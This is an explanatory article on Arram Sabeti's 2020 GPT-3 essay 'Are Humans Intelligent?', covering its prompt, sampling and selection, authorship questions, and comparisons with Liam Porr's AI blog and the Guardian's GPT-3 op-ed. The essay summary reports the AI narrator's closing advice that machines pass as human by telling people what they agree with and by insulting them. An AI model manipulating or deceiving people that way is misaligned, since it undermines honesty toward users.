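# "Are Humans Intelligent? A Salty AI Op-Ed": Arram Sabeti's GPT-3 Essay of 2020

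## The essay, its author and the model that wrote it

*Are Humans Intelligent? A Salty AI Op-Ed* is a satirical essay of a little under 1,500 words in which an artificial intelligence doubts that humans can think. Arram Sabeti, a start-up founder in San Francisco, posted it on his personal blog on 31 July 2020. He generated the text with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a research paper that May and begun opening to outside users in June. Sabeti wrote a short prompt and picked the best responses. By his account, GPT-3 wrote everything after the prompt.

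Sabeti explained that so many people were debating whether computers can be intelligent that "I thought it only fair to ask an AI". There was plenty of such debate that month. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, in MIT Technology Review (2020), had attributed the program's fluency to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". On 30 July, the day before Sabeti's post, the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), a collection of short pieces on what the system meant for philosophy. Sabeti mentioned neither, so it is unclear which debate he had in mind.

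In his headline, Sabeti calls the piece a "salty" op-ed, which can mislead. "Salty" is slang for sour or resentful, and an op-ed is an opinion piece that a newspaper publishes from an outside contributor, but no newspaper was involved here. Sabeti had asked GPT-3 for "an essay" with dry humour and insightful analogies, and the piece itself is titled *Human Intelligence?*, with the byline "by an AI".

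### GPT-3 and the private beta

GPT-3 was a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a given text. It processed text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A person supplied some text, called the prompt, and GPT-3 added more, called the completion, one token at a time. For each token, the model assigned a probability to every possible choice, and the software drew one at random according to those probabilities and added it to the text. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same prompt can give different completions on different runs.

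Sabeti published some of these probabilities in another post that July, about nonsense questions. He used a prompt with instructions to answer nonsense with "yo be real", then asked GPT-3 how many bonks are in a quoit. He reported that the model gave "yo" a probability of 35.91% as the next token and "A" 17.50%. When he typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 went on to write that a quoit has two bonks.

A user who dislikes a completion can ask for another. Choosing which completions to keep is selection, whereas editing means cutting, reordering or rewording the text afterwards. The difference matters when judging how much of an essay like this one is the model's own work.

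GPT-3 stood out in 2020 for its size. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a network with 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion, and the largest other model the paper lists had 17 billion. The researchers changed only one component of GPT-2's architecture and scaled up the network, the data and the length of training.

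GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of them came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, 22% from a second collection of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia. The Common Crawl pages dated from 2016 to 2019, so the training text presumably included years of argument about whether machines can think, but none of the July 2020 argument about GPT-3.

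Researchers had usually trained a language model further for each new task, on thousands of examples. In the paper's main finding, Brown and colleagues showed that a large enough model could often do a new task from a description in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. Sabeti used the same method when he gave a general-purpose model a description of the piece he wanted. The prompt and completion together had to fit within 2,048 tokens.

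Few people could do the same. OpenAI (2020) announced on 11 June that outsiders could apply to use its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and get a completion back. The company chose "a private beta rather than general availability" because it could not anticipate all the technology's consequences. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* (2020), use was free for the first two months, but only for customers OpenAI judged qualified. OpenAI later counted tens of thousands of applications. Most people with an opinion about GPT-3 that summer must have formed it without using the model, from the samples that users like Sabeti chose to post.

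### Sabeti and his posts of July 2020

Before he used GPT-3, Sabeti founded an office catering company, ZeroCater. He recounts in *About Me* that he moved to San Francisco, joined the video company Justin.tv as its fifth employee, found ordering the staff's lunches a logistical nightmare, and built a business around the problem. He ran ZeroCater for nine years, then handed over the role of chief executive in 2018 and stayed on as chairman. By 2020, MIT Technology Review was introducing him as a "developer and artist".

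The magazine dated OpenAI's "drip-feeding" of access to the middle of July. Sabeti must have had access slightly earlier, because he published his first post on the model, *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*, on 9 July. It collects samples of the model's writing, including a Harry Potter screenplay in the style of Raymond Chandler, an essay on start-ups on Mars in the style of Paul Graham, and a user manual for a time machine. He was "blown away", and thought that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can) might not be far off.

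Sabeti published seven more posts in July. *A Human-AI Collaborative Sci-fi Story*, a tale in seven short chapters that took him about four hours, appeared on 13 July. Next were poems about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss, then a stand-up routine about San Francisco for Jerry Seinfeld and Eddie Murphy, then a sketch in which the investor Peter Thiel begs Larry Page, a founder of Google, not to take questions on Reddit. The test with nonsense questions is from 25 July. The op-ed and *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* are both dated 31 July. The latter compares the story openings that GPT-3 produced from four slightly different prompts. After July, Sabeti published a Terry Pratchett pastiche, an interview with Marcus Aurelius and *The Generative Age*, which forecasts films made to order by AI.

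Most of the July pieces are pastiche. Sabeti named an author or performer in the prompt, and GPT-3 wrote a text in that person's style. The op-ed also fits this pattern, with "an AI" in the byline where earlier pieces had Chandler or Dr. Seuss. The essay's "I" is best read as a character, whom the summary below calls the narrator.

### The argument of the essay

The narrator first observes that humans claim to be intelligent, yet every attempt to define the word has failed. The narrator then proposes a new definition, "intelligence is whatever humans do", and undertakes to prove it superior to all its predecessors. The proof is a list of things that people have got wrong. They thought the Earth was flat, then that the Sun went round it. They believed in alchemy, phrenology, bloodletting and homeopathy, and were mistaken about how best to harvest crops and cure the sick. The list also counts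 an expanding universe as an error, although cosmologists still hold that view. Much of the comedy comes from defending a definition that flatters humans with examples that count against them. The narrator also uses an old rhetorical device, raising the subject of morality by declining to discuss it because "the list is long and depressing". The list appears several paragraphs later.

The narrator then tries some more serious definitions of intelligence. The narrator rejects the ability to form correct hypotheses because humans have failed at that thousands of times, and the ability to make correct decisions because of their record in politics, the economy, medicine "and almost everything else". The remaining definition is the ability to do things humans do. The narrator says that humans have mostly been "sitting around doing nothing" for all but the last 5,000 of their 200,000 years, and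 concludes that intelligence is the ability to do nothing.

The conclusion is absurd but follows from the definition, and the narrator presents it seriously. The narrator says humans "do nothing for a living", as if idleness were a job, and counts an AI that "can do nothing like a human" as their equal. The second phrase can mean either that the machine idles as people do or that it behaves nothing like them.

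The middle of the essay covers the brain, consciousness and the emotions, in that order. The narrator opens each topic with "Now, let's talk about" and a remark on how proud humans have always been of it, then criticizes it. In the section on the brain, the narrator reverses the usual question of whether a computer can match a brain. The narrator judges the brain by its calculating speed, its storage and the complexity of the programs it can run, and concludes that it is "the worst computer in the known universe".

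"Here's how it works", the narrator continues, in the tone of a technical manual. The brain takes in information and tries to form a hypothesis, but this is slow, so it enlists the mouth. Within a few lines the two are trading insults. The mouth starts with "Hey, you look fat in those pants", the brain repeats the remark with "No" in front of it, and after five rounds they have reached "you suck more". The narrator then resumes the explanation without commenting on the exchange. If the mouth and brain agree, the brain takes its hypothesis to be correct, and if they differ, it changes its mind.

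The passage relies on repetition and a sudden drop in tone, both of which suited GPT-3. When he posted the Reddit sketch, Sabeti had remarked that comedy was the easiest thing to get out of the model, partly because it so often carried a joke to extremes. Gwern Branwen, another early user, likewise found in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020) that it handled satire well and struggled with common sense. The quarrel shows a little of both the satire and the poor common sense. The narrator brings in a second person for the mouth to talk to, then loses track of them, so the brain ends up answering its own mouth.

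The narrator argues that because the brain is a bad computer, consciousness, "if it exists", must be bad as well. The phrase "if it exists" applies to humans the doubt that philosophers usually direct at machines. It is also nearly all that the essay offers on whether humans have conscious experiences, although the prompt had expressly raised that question. The narrator instead asks what good consciousness has done, finds that it has brought pain, anxiety and fear, and calls it "a terrible accident". The narrator then considers the objection that consciousness might make people more moral, and replies with the list it had earlier declined to give, which includes slavery, genocide, the Crusades and witch hunts. There is less humour here, and the paragraph reads much like a sincere indictment.

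The essay improves again when it turns to emotions, the subject of its longest paragraph. Humans liken their feelings to fireworks in the chest, but the narrator describes a row from the outside, as a naturalist might describe geese. One person is angry and cannot explain why, so he shouts. The other does not understand the accusation, which makes her angry, so she shouts back. Bystanders decide that the first person is in the wrong and join in. Soon the whole room is "yelling and screaming" and nobody knows what started it. This may be the funniest part of the piece, because each step is plausible by itself and the narrator shows no surprise at any of them.

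The essay's last definition of intelligence is shouting at other humans, believing those who say things you agree with, and being "incapable of critical thinking". A paragraph that begins "In conclusion", like a school essay, then sums up the earlier claims and adds a new one that nothing before it leads up to, that "the mind is a prison".

In the last paragraph, the narrator addresses any machines among the essay's readers and tells them that they have just learned the secret of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The narrator advises AIs to say things that people will agree with, so that people don't notice what they are talking to, and to insult people and make them angry. People will take an AI that does this well enough for a human, and therefore for intelligent. The advice follows from the rest of the essay, since a machine that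 trades insults is, on the narrator's evidence, doing what humans do. Until this point the essay seems to be addressed to people, but the ending presents it as a training manual for machines, and its last words to them are "So, good luck!"

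## How the essay was made: prompt, sampling and selection

Sabeti shaped the essay by writing the prompt and choosing among the responses, which GPT-3 generated by random sampling. He published the prompt but wrote very little about how he chose, which limits what anyone can conclude from the essay.

### The prompt

GPT-3 continued text and had no special training in following instructions, so Sabeti gave it the kind of note an editor might put above an essay, rather than a command to write one. The note described the essay as though it already existed, which made the essay itself the most natural continuation.

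Nearly every phrase of the note shaped the essay. "Here's an essay" set the genre, which is why the text argues for a thesis and has a paragraph that starts "In conclusion". "Written by an Artificial Intelligence" set the speaker, which is why the narrator describes humans from outside. Sabeti also chose the thesis before GPT-3 wrote anything, because he described the essay as being about "how it's doubtful" that people think, where a neutral prompt would have used "whether". His phrase "messy biological processes" supplied some of the contempt, though neither "messy" nor "biological" appears in the essay.

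In the second sentence of his prompt, Sabeti also asks whether humans are conscious "given the limitations of their brains", taking those limitations for granted. GPT-3 turned the clause into an argument that the brain is a bad computer and consciousness must therefore be bad too.

The description in the prompt ends with a promise of dry humour and insightful analogies. Sabeti called the result "surprisingly sarcastic and biting", but the sarcasm is not very surprising when the prompt describes a dry machine that doubts whether humans can think. The bite is more surprising, because nothing in the prompt calls for a catalogue of atrocities or advice on insulting people. The description also doesn't mention emotions, the quarrel between brain and mouth, the Turing test, or the idea of defining intelligence as whatever humans do.

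It is less certain exactly where the prompt ends, because Sabeti marked it in bold type, which plain-text copies of the essay lose. He certainly wrote the three-sentence description. He probably wrote the title and byline too, because a sample prompt he printed the same day consists of a description, a title and a byline. The description is about "thinking" and uses the word "intelligence" only in the name "Artificial Intelligence". The title is *Human Intelligence?*, and the essay begins with the question of what intelligence means. The title therefore started the search for a definition that runs through the whole piece. If GPT-3 wrote the title, the model made this effective change of subject by itself.

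### Four prompts for one story

The sample prompt comes from Sabeti's test of how much a prompt's wording matters, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. He invented a story title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. The version he expected to work best introduced an "award winning" story. The next introduced the story without praise, the third was in the voice of an amateur who hopes readers will "plz enjoy" the work, and the last credited the story to fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction.

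Sabeti published five story openings for each prompt, all generated with the same settings. He described them as the first five results, with no cherry-picking. That is nearly right, except that he left out four of his 24 tries because they produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. He also cut some very long sentences short and removed a few line breaks. He still selected much less than in most of his posts, and he gave the failure rate.

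Sabeti got the results he expected. The "award winning" line produced a crowd gathering at a ship "like pilgrims at an altar", and the fanfiction.net line produced children who run home to report black things in the soil, which scientists identify as cockroaches. He noticed more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fanfiction.net group. He did not mention that three of the five "award winning" stories open with the title phrase and build on it, while the plain "short story" group includes one story about a robbery over a notebook computer and another about a tired truck driver, neither visibly linked to the title.

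The groups overlap in quality, though. One of the fanfiction.net stories, about a hunter who gets only chigger bites and a can of beans, is better than several of the supposed prize-winners. The test is convincing evidence of a change in style but weaker evidence for a ranking of quality, because Sabeti judged the stories himself, knowing which prompt each came from, and there were only five openings.

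The word "insightful" in the op-ed's prompt serves the same purpose as "award winning" did here, steering GPT-3 towards the kind of writing people praise. Sabeti published no essays from altered versions of the op-ed prompt, so we cannot tell how much of the humour came from requesting it in the prompt.

### Sampling

A setting called temperature, or T, partly determines how much two essays from the op-ed prompt would have differed. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. In Sabeti's question about bonks and quoits, GPT-3 gave "yo" about 2.05 times the probability of "A". A temperature of 0.75 would raise that ratio to 2.6, and 0.5 would raise it to 4.2. Sabeti used zero for those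 questions because he wanted the most likely answer, and recommended a high setting for creative work. For the story test he listed the temperature as "75", presumably meaning 0.75.

The larger source of variety is that each token GPT-3 draws becomes part of the text it continues, so an early difference changes the odds for everything after it. The probability of a whole paragraph is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a paragraph has 100 tokens, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, GPT-3 would reproduce it exactly about once in 38,000 tries. A retry gives the user a new text from the same prompt, and it improves on the last one only by luck.

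Once a pattern appears in the text, GPT-3 can also keep repeating it. Sabeti's prompt for the Seinfeld and Murphy routine mentioned San Francisco's rents, crime and homelessness, but not the excrement on its streets. GPT-3 had Seinfeld bring it up, and from then on the routine was about little else. Sabeti called this a "self reinforcing cycle" and later counted 68 comparisons of the city to excrement. The op-ed introduces three topics with "Now, let's talk about" and follows each with a remark on human pride. This repetition may well have the same origin, since the first use of the formula became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing, and by the third topic there were two examples to copy.

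At the usual rate of about four tokens to three words, the essay comes to nearly 2,000 tokens, close to GPT-3's limit of 2,048. When Sabeti made "The Eye of Thuban", his science-fiction story of 13 July, he had to keep deleting the top of the text to make room at the bottom, and the model lost track of earlier events. The op-ed shows no sign of this problem. Its concluding paragraph repeats the words "intelligence is whatever humans do", which appear elsewhere only in the opening paragraph, so GPT-3 was probably still working from the opening when it wrote the conclusion. This doesn't show whether Sabeti generated the essay in one run or in many small steps.

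### What Sabeti disclosed about selection

In *Are Humans Intelligent?* Sabeti said only this much about selection: he had picked the best responses, "as with previous posts". The plural "responses" suggests that he chose more than once, and the mention of previous posts makes his method in those relevant too.

Sabeti's method varied. For his first post, *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*, he picked the best of a few tries for about two thirds of the examples, and otherwise did not have to work hard. For "The Eye of Thuban", he generated a few sentences at a time and deleted any he disliked, usually because they were boring or contradicted the story so far. The poems in *Elon Musk By Dr. Seuss (GPT-3)* (2020) took several hours of deleting and retrying lines, mainly because GPT-3 rhymed badly. He also changed some of those prompts partway through a poem, and included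 a couple of real Dr. Seuss poems in the prompt that he left out of the post.

Sabeti did more to shape the Reddit sketch. He reran lines until he found them funny, and occasionally saved a good line that did not fit and put it back in later. Reordering lines this way counts as editing, even though GPT-3 wrote them. His usual assurance that the AI wrote everything outside the bold type was still true, but he had intervened more than a reader would guess from it.

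Sabeti gave his most exact account of how he selected GPT-3's output on 11 August, eleven days after the op-ed. It concerned the Terry Pratchett pastiche in *AI Fan Fiction* (2020), for which he wrote a script that offered twelve continuations at each step. He picked one, the script added it to the story, and GPT-3 produced twelve more. Early on he seldom needed a second batch, but near the end he averaged five to ten extra batches, or 60 to 120 suggestions, per decision. He said many of the rejected options were good enough, but he wanted the story to go in a particular direction and to finish before it hit the length limit. Nothing indicates that he used the script for the op-ed.

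Readers cannot tell how many responses Sabeti rejected for the op-ed, whether he chose by the sentence, the paragraph or the page, or what settings he used. He also did not say whether he moved any text or gave the model extra examples. Fuller disclosure would not have taken much space. *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, a 2022 blog post about writing an essay with a later GPT-3 model, lists every setting, including a temperature of 0.77 and a "best of" value of 18. The "best of" setting automated some of the selection by making the software generate 18 completions and return the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The blogger started from a title and a key sentence, tidied each result, added a new key sentence, and repeated this five or six times. The post shows each step with the human's words in bold, so readers can see who wrote what.

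### How much selection could matter

Max Woolf, another early user, gave GPT-3 his own tweets and asked for more like them. He estimated that 30–40% of the results were usable as comedy, compared with 5–10% when he had done the same with GPT-2. Nobody has a comparable figure for the op-ed, but Woolf's can be used in a hypothetical calculation.

The essay has 17 paragraphs after the byline. Suppose that 35% of the paragraphs GPT-3 wrote from this prompt were good enough to publish. If Sabeti had let the model write the whole essay in one run, the chance of getting 17 usable paragraphs in a row would have been 0.35^17, or about 2 in 100 million. If he instead generated one paragraph at a time and retried each until it was good, he would have needed a little under three tries per paragraph on average and about 49 for the whole essay, which is perhaps an afternoon's work.

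The exact rate hardly matters within Woolf's range. The step-by-step method takes about 57 tries at a 30% success rate and about 43 at 40%, and the odds against a clean run are in the millions at either rate. GPT-3 would need to get about 96% of its paragraphs right to have an even chance of a clean run.

The calculation assumes that every paragraph has the same chance of success and that one paragraph's quality doesn't affect the next, but neither is likely. GPT-3 continues the existing text, so good paragraphs should make another good one more probable, and the odds of an uninterrupted run should be better than calculated. Endings seem to be harder, given the 60 to 120 suggestions per decision in the Pratchett story, and tweets are much shorter than paragraphs. Still, Sabeti's own impression is consistent with the calculation. In *The Generative Age* he wrote that GPT-3 was generally coherent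 for only a paragraph or two, but that a person who generated several paragraphs and picked the best could get surprisingly good results. The op-ed probably shows the best third or so of GPT-3's output, rather than what it usually wrote or what it understood.

### Who wrote it?

Sabeti's own credits don't establish how he and GPT-3 divided the work. He signed "The Eye of Thuban" as by GPT-3 and himself, and remarked that it "took me around four hours to write", a few lines before insisting that he hadn't written a single word of it. The bylines on the op-ed ("by an AI") and the Pratchett pastiche ("By Terry Pratchett") are there only to set the style. When the blog (Roughly) Daily reposted part of the op-ed, it said that Sabeti "gave a prompt to GPT-3" and "it wrote" the piece, without mentioning his selection of the output.

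Copyright law offers a more careful way to divide the credit, although the rulings came years after the essay and mostly concern pictures. In the United States a machine cannot be the author. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, leaving in place a ruling against him. Thaler, a computer scientist, had sought copyright for a picture made by his own AI system.

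A person who uses AI may have a claim to copyright, depending on what they did. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), concluded that creative arrangement or modification of the output can earn protection, but that merely providing prompts cannot. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the Office's examples, a generated picture of a cat. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, or mention the stray human hand that appeared in the picture. The Office took this as proof that a prompt gives too little control over the result, and rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes this. On that reasoning, Sabeti's three sentences would not make him the author of the essay, whose best jokes are not mentioned in them. Other countries may be more generous. ArentFox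 Schiff's *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Copyright* notes that a Beijing court in 2023 recognized the user of an image generator as the author, based on the user's prompts and modifications.

The same law firm describes an American registration that covers the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of AI-generated material but not the material itself. This comes closest to what Sabeti may have done. If he built the op-ed from dozens of separately chosen passages, he has a fair claim to the arrangement, and "by GPT-3 and Arram Sabeti" would have been a more accurate byline. If he generated five complete essays and posted the funniest, he was closer to an editor choosing among submissions, and only the idea for the essay was his.

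## How it spread, and the Guardian's GPT-3 essay

There is little sign that many people read the op-ed in 2020. No visitor or share counts for it seem to be public, and searches turn up no thread about it on Reddit or on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The clearest trace is a repost on the blog (Roughly) Daily in mid-October, eleven weeks after Sabeti published the essay. The post, *I am so clever that sometimes I don't understand a single word*, takes its title from Oscar Wilde. It reprinted the essay's opening and stopped at the question "So, what does it mean to be intelligent?" Its readers therefore saw the new definition of intelligence and the list of human errors, but not the quarrel between brain and mouth or the advice to machines.

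Another website also has an archived copy of the essay, but this shows only that someone wanted to keep it. Thousands of people may have read the essay without leaving any record, but there is no evidence that it went viral.

### The samples that journalists chose

Sabeti got plenty of press attention for his other posts. Before the op-ed existed, MIT Technology Review opened *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* with his tweet that using the model "feels like seeing the future". The Economist began an article in August with his Dr. Seuss-style poem about Elon Musk, and Business Insider then devoted a story to the poem, *'Your tweets are a blight'*. In Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems*, Aaron Robertson printed part of the Harry Potter screenplay but liked the Musk poems better. Nature's 2021 feature "Robo-writers" quoted Sabeti's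 first post.

In August, The Economist chose the poem over the op-ed. The poem was easier to quote, since "Once there was a man / who really was a Musk" takes up two lines and needs no introduction, whereas the op-ed's funniest passages depend on a long build-up. Musk had also helped to found OpenAI, which made a poem mocking him more newsworthy.

As the samples spread, accounts of them tended to leave out Sabeti's part in the work. Neither Business Insider nor Literary Hub mentioned the hours he had spent on the Musk poems. Business Insider also promised the poem "in full" but printed only a few verses, with an ellipsis in the middle.

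Much of the op-ed's appeal probably comes from the reversal of roles in the debate about machine intelligence. A reader who knows that a program produced the text can enjoy each insult both as a joke about people and as a surprising thing for a program to write.

Mistakes also matter less in comedy. When Sabeti posted his sketch about Reddit, he cited the "Rule of Funny", which lets a writer violate logic or common sense if the laugh is big enough, and called it perfect for AI-generated humour. The rule helps the op-ed when the brain starts arguing with its own mouth. Most readers will assume the slip is deliberate because the piece is satire, though it would look like a malfunction in a news report.

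### Liam Porr's blog

On 31 July, the day Sabeti posted his essay, a blogger called Adolos published an advice post titled "What makes a master isn't success, but expecting failure". Adolos was Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, who was using GPT-3 to write the blog without telling his readers. According to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020), Porr couldn't use the model himself, so he asked a doctoral student who had access to run his prompts. He wrote a headline and an introduction for each post, chose the best of several completions, and pasted it into the blog with very little editing.

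One of the posts, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News in July, with 198 points and 71 comments. The blog got about 26,000 views and 60 subscribers. Porr confessed on 3 August in a post listed as "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics" in the archive of his blog, *Nothing but Words* (2020). The story reached the press two weeks later. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) reported that people had voted for the post because they thought it was real.

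TechTalks' writer was less impressed after reading the Hacker News discussion. Only one of its 22 comment threads expressed approval of the article's points. In most of the others, people shared their own experiences of being unproductive, and a few argued about the headline, which Porr had written. The view count is also a poor measure of the prose, because people click on a title before reading the text. Porr's numbers are good evidence that a human-written headline on a popular subject attracts programmers, but much weaker evidence that GPT-3's prose convinced them.

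Porr stressed that only one person had written to ask whether the blog was AI-generated, but several Hacker News commenters guessed that GPT-3 had written it, and other users downvoted at least one of them. Readers who noticed something odd about an unknown blog had little reason to say so. Still, many technically minded readers saw the post without a general outcry, which would have been hard to imagine with GPT-2.

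TechTalks also suspected that Porr had written more than he admitted. It pointed to the sentence "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another" in one post, since GPT-3 had no information that its text would appear on a blog. This is weak evidence, because Porr's introductions presumably read like the start of a blog post, and the web pages used to train GPT-3 would have included many bloggers' references to their blogs. The stronger reason for doubt is that nobody else could rerun the prompts, since Porr had not published the settings or marked where each introduction ended.

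Like Sabeti, Porr chose a kind of writing that hid the model's weaknesses. He thought GPT-3 was good at "beautiful language that touches emotion" and poor at hard logic, so he picked productivity and self-help. Readers of that genre expect encouragement and personal anecdotes, and they rarely check whether the anecdotes are true.

### "A robot wrote this entire article"

The Guardian published its GPT-3 essay on 8 September 2020, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, came up with the idea and worked with Porr, who ran the prompts. She told Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, that an AI-written bedtime story had inspired her. Nothing suggests that she had seen Sabeti's op-ed, and the two pieces could be similar even if she hadn't, since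 asking GPT-3 for its opinion of humanity was an obvious idea.

The prompt was an instruction to write an op-ed of around 500 words in simple, concise language, focusing on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI", followed by an opening for GPT-3 to continue. In the opening, the speaker says it is an artificial intelligence, mentions Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and promises, "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me."

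Because GPT-3 worked by continuing text, the Guardian's opening probably mattered more than its instruction. The opening supplied a speaker, an opponent, a thesis and a style of short, flat sentences. Sabeti's description had served much the same purpose from outside the essay, but the Guardian's opening was part of the essay, so readers could easily mistake the human words for the model's.

Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking into one article. In a note below the text, the editors said they could have run one essay whole but wanted to "capture the different styles and registers of the AI". They cut lines and paragraphs and reordered some. They said this was no different from editing a human op-ed and took less time than many.

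TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI* puts the finished article at a little over 1,100 words and the raw material at 4,000, presumably from eight essays of 500 words each. On those figures, the editors kept just over a quarter. The rest was not necessarily bad, since eight essays from the same prompt are bound to repeat one another and a newspaper needs only one.

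In the published essay, the speaker insists that wiping out humanity would be "a rather useless endeavor" but also says, less reassuringly, that humans must go on "hating and fighting each other" while it sits in the background. Sabeti's narrator holds a similar view of people, although Sabeti had asked GPT-3 for doubts about human thinking and the Guardian had asked for comfort. Fictional machines often show contempt for humans, so GPT-3 had plenty of examples to draw on for either assignment.

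Tobitt reported that the Guardian article had been shared more than 46,000 times by 11 September and was among the ten most-read pieces on the newspaper's website. TechTalks counted more than 58,000 shares a few days later. These figures show a far larger audience than any recorded for Sabeti's essay, but the Guardian's name, the headline and the argument over the editing all contributed, so the numbers are weak evidence of which piece was better.

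### The argument over the editing

Critics objected within hours. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) complained that the newspaper had published neither GPT-3's eight original essays nor a list of its changes, so nobody could tell whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved most of the credit. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet". Daniel Leufer, a Mozilla fellow, said it would have been interesting to see all eight essays, and that splicing them misinformed anyone who did not read the small print.

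The Next Web went further and guessed that the editors had thrown away a lot of incomprehensible text. Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that running just one of the essays "would have been fine". Outsiders could not check either claim without the originals. TechTalks objected on grounds of fairness. Its writer had worked for many publications, and none had invited him to submit eight versions of an article so that they could use the best parts.

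Charlie Beckett, who ran a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, was milder. He told Tobitt that the Guardian's essay was "a reasonable piece of journalism" and a good example of journalists supervising a text generator. But he counted "more human than robot errors" and disliked the "scary robots" of the headline, because GPT-3 was software, not an autonomous machine. He also found it odd that readers had to reach the end to learn that humans had written the prompts and edited the text.

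Fontanella-Khan defended the splicing as normal practice. When a writer sends in a piece, she said, editors pull out the most interesting arguments: "It's what we do with human writers." She found some of the essays cheeky and others earnest, and wanted readers to see the range. Publishing only one would have hidden it, and publishing all eight "seemed like just too much".

Her reply works if the article was meant to be an enjoyable column, but it is much less convincing if the article was meant to demonstrate what GPT-3 could do, as the headline implied. An editor who trims a senator's column is not testing whether the senator can write. A human writer can also object to the changes, and rarely submits eight drafts for the editor to choose from. Fontanella-Khan called the piece representative of GPT-3's best outputs, but the model never produced those paragraphs in that order. Readers therefore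 couldn't use it to judge whether GPT-3 could hold an argument together over 1,100 words, which was one of the abilities they most wanted to assess. The Guardian could have answered most of the criticism by linking to the eight originals from its note.

Other publications' coverage shows how the editing misled people. RMIT, an Australian university, published an explainer whose author expected readers to be astonished at how "coherent and stylistically consistent" the essay was, but went on to ask whether software had really written the whole article. Fontanella-Khan had picked the passages for their variety, so some of the consistency must have come from the way she and her colleagues fitted them together. Junkee's *'The Guardian' Published An Op-Ed By An AI* described the piece as "written entirely by an AI" and quoted, as GPT-3's own argument, the promise that AI will not destroy humans,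 which came from the human-written opening. Junkee's writer also quoted the Guardian's instruction to GPT-3, and so had probably read the note explaining this. In November, Mind Matters still ran the headline *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020), a question the note should have settled.

| | Sabeti's essay | Porr's blog | The Guardian's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
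| Venue | Personal blog | Pseudonymous blog on Substack | Newspaper website |
| Prompt | Three-sentence description, probably with title and byline | Headline and introduction for each post | Instruction and an opening passage |
| Selection | "Best responses", number unknown | Best of several completions | Best parts of eight essays |
| Editing | None disclosed | Very little, reportedly | Passages from different essays combined, cut and reordered |
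| Disclosure | Above the essay, with the prompt in bold | None until 3 August 2020 | Note below the essay |

The Guardian was criticized far more than Sabeti, yet it told readers more about its method. It gave the number of essays and described the kinds of changes its editors had made, while *Are Humans Intelligent?* includes neither. But Sabeti mentioned his selection above the essay and did not claim in the headline that a robot had done everything. He was also a hobbyist posting jokes on his own site, and readers reasonably expect more from a newspaper, especially when it promotes a piece on the basis of its authorship.

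### AI text in opinion pages by 2025

In 2020 a newspaper could attract readers by announcing that a machine had written an op-ed, but by 2025 AI text was appearing in opinion pages unannounced. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used the detection program Pangram to check 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Pangram flagged 0.1% of the pieces from 2022 as wholly or partly AI-generated, and 3.4% of those from 2025. It flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces that the three papers published between June and September 2025, but only 0.71% of their news articles from the same months.

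Detectors make mistakes, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes this one. Their most useful check was on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when very few contributors could have been using AI. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.10%. If it erred at the same rate on the pieces from 2025, about one flag in 34 was wrong. The researchers also compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles. The two agreed on 98.4% of those Pangram considered human and 78.4% of those it considered AI-generated. The rise looks real, but a flag is not enough evidence to accuse a particular writer.

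A flag also doesn't show how the writer used AI. In the summer of 2025, 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces were in Pangram's "mixed" category, meaning that some passages looked human and others did not. The writer of such a piece may have asked a chatbot to tidy a few paragraphs or to draft most of the argument. Across all three years, Pangram labelled only 0.11% of the opinion pieces, about 50, as wholly AI-generated. That is so close to its error rate that the study offers little evidence that these newspapers ran op-eds written entirely by AI.

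Most of the 219 authors with at least one flagged piece were occasional contributors, including senators, governors, chief executives and Nobel laureates. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Russell and colleagues suggest that guest writers lack a newsroom's editorial support. Another possibility is that public figures have long had staff draft their articles, and the staff now use AI. Pangram cannot detect whether the named author or an assistant used the chatbot.

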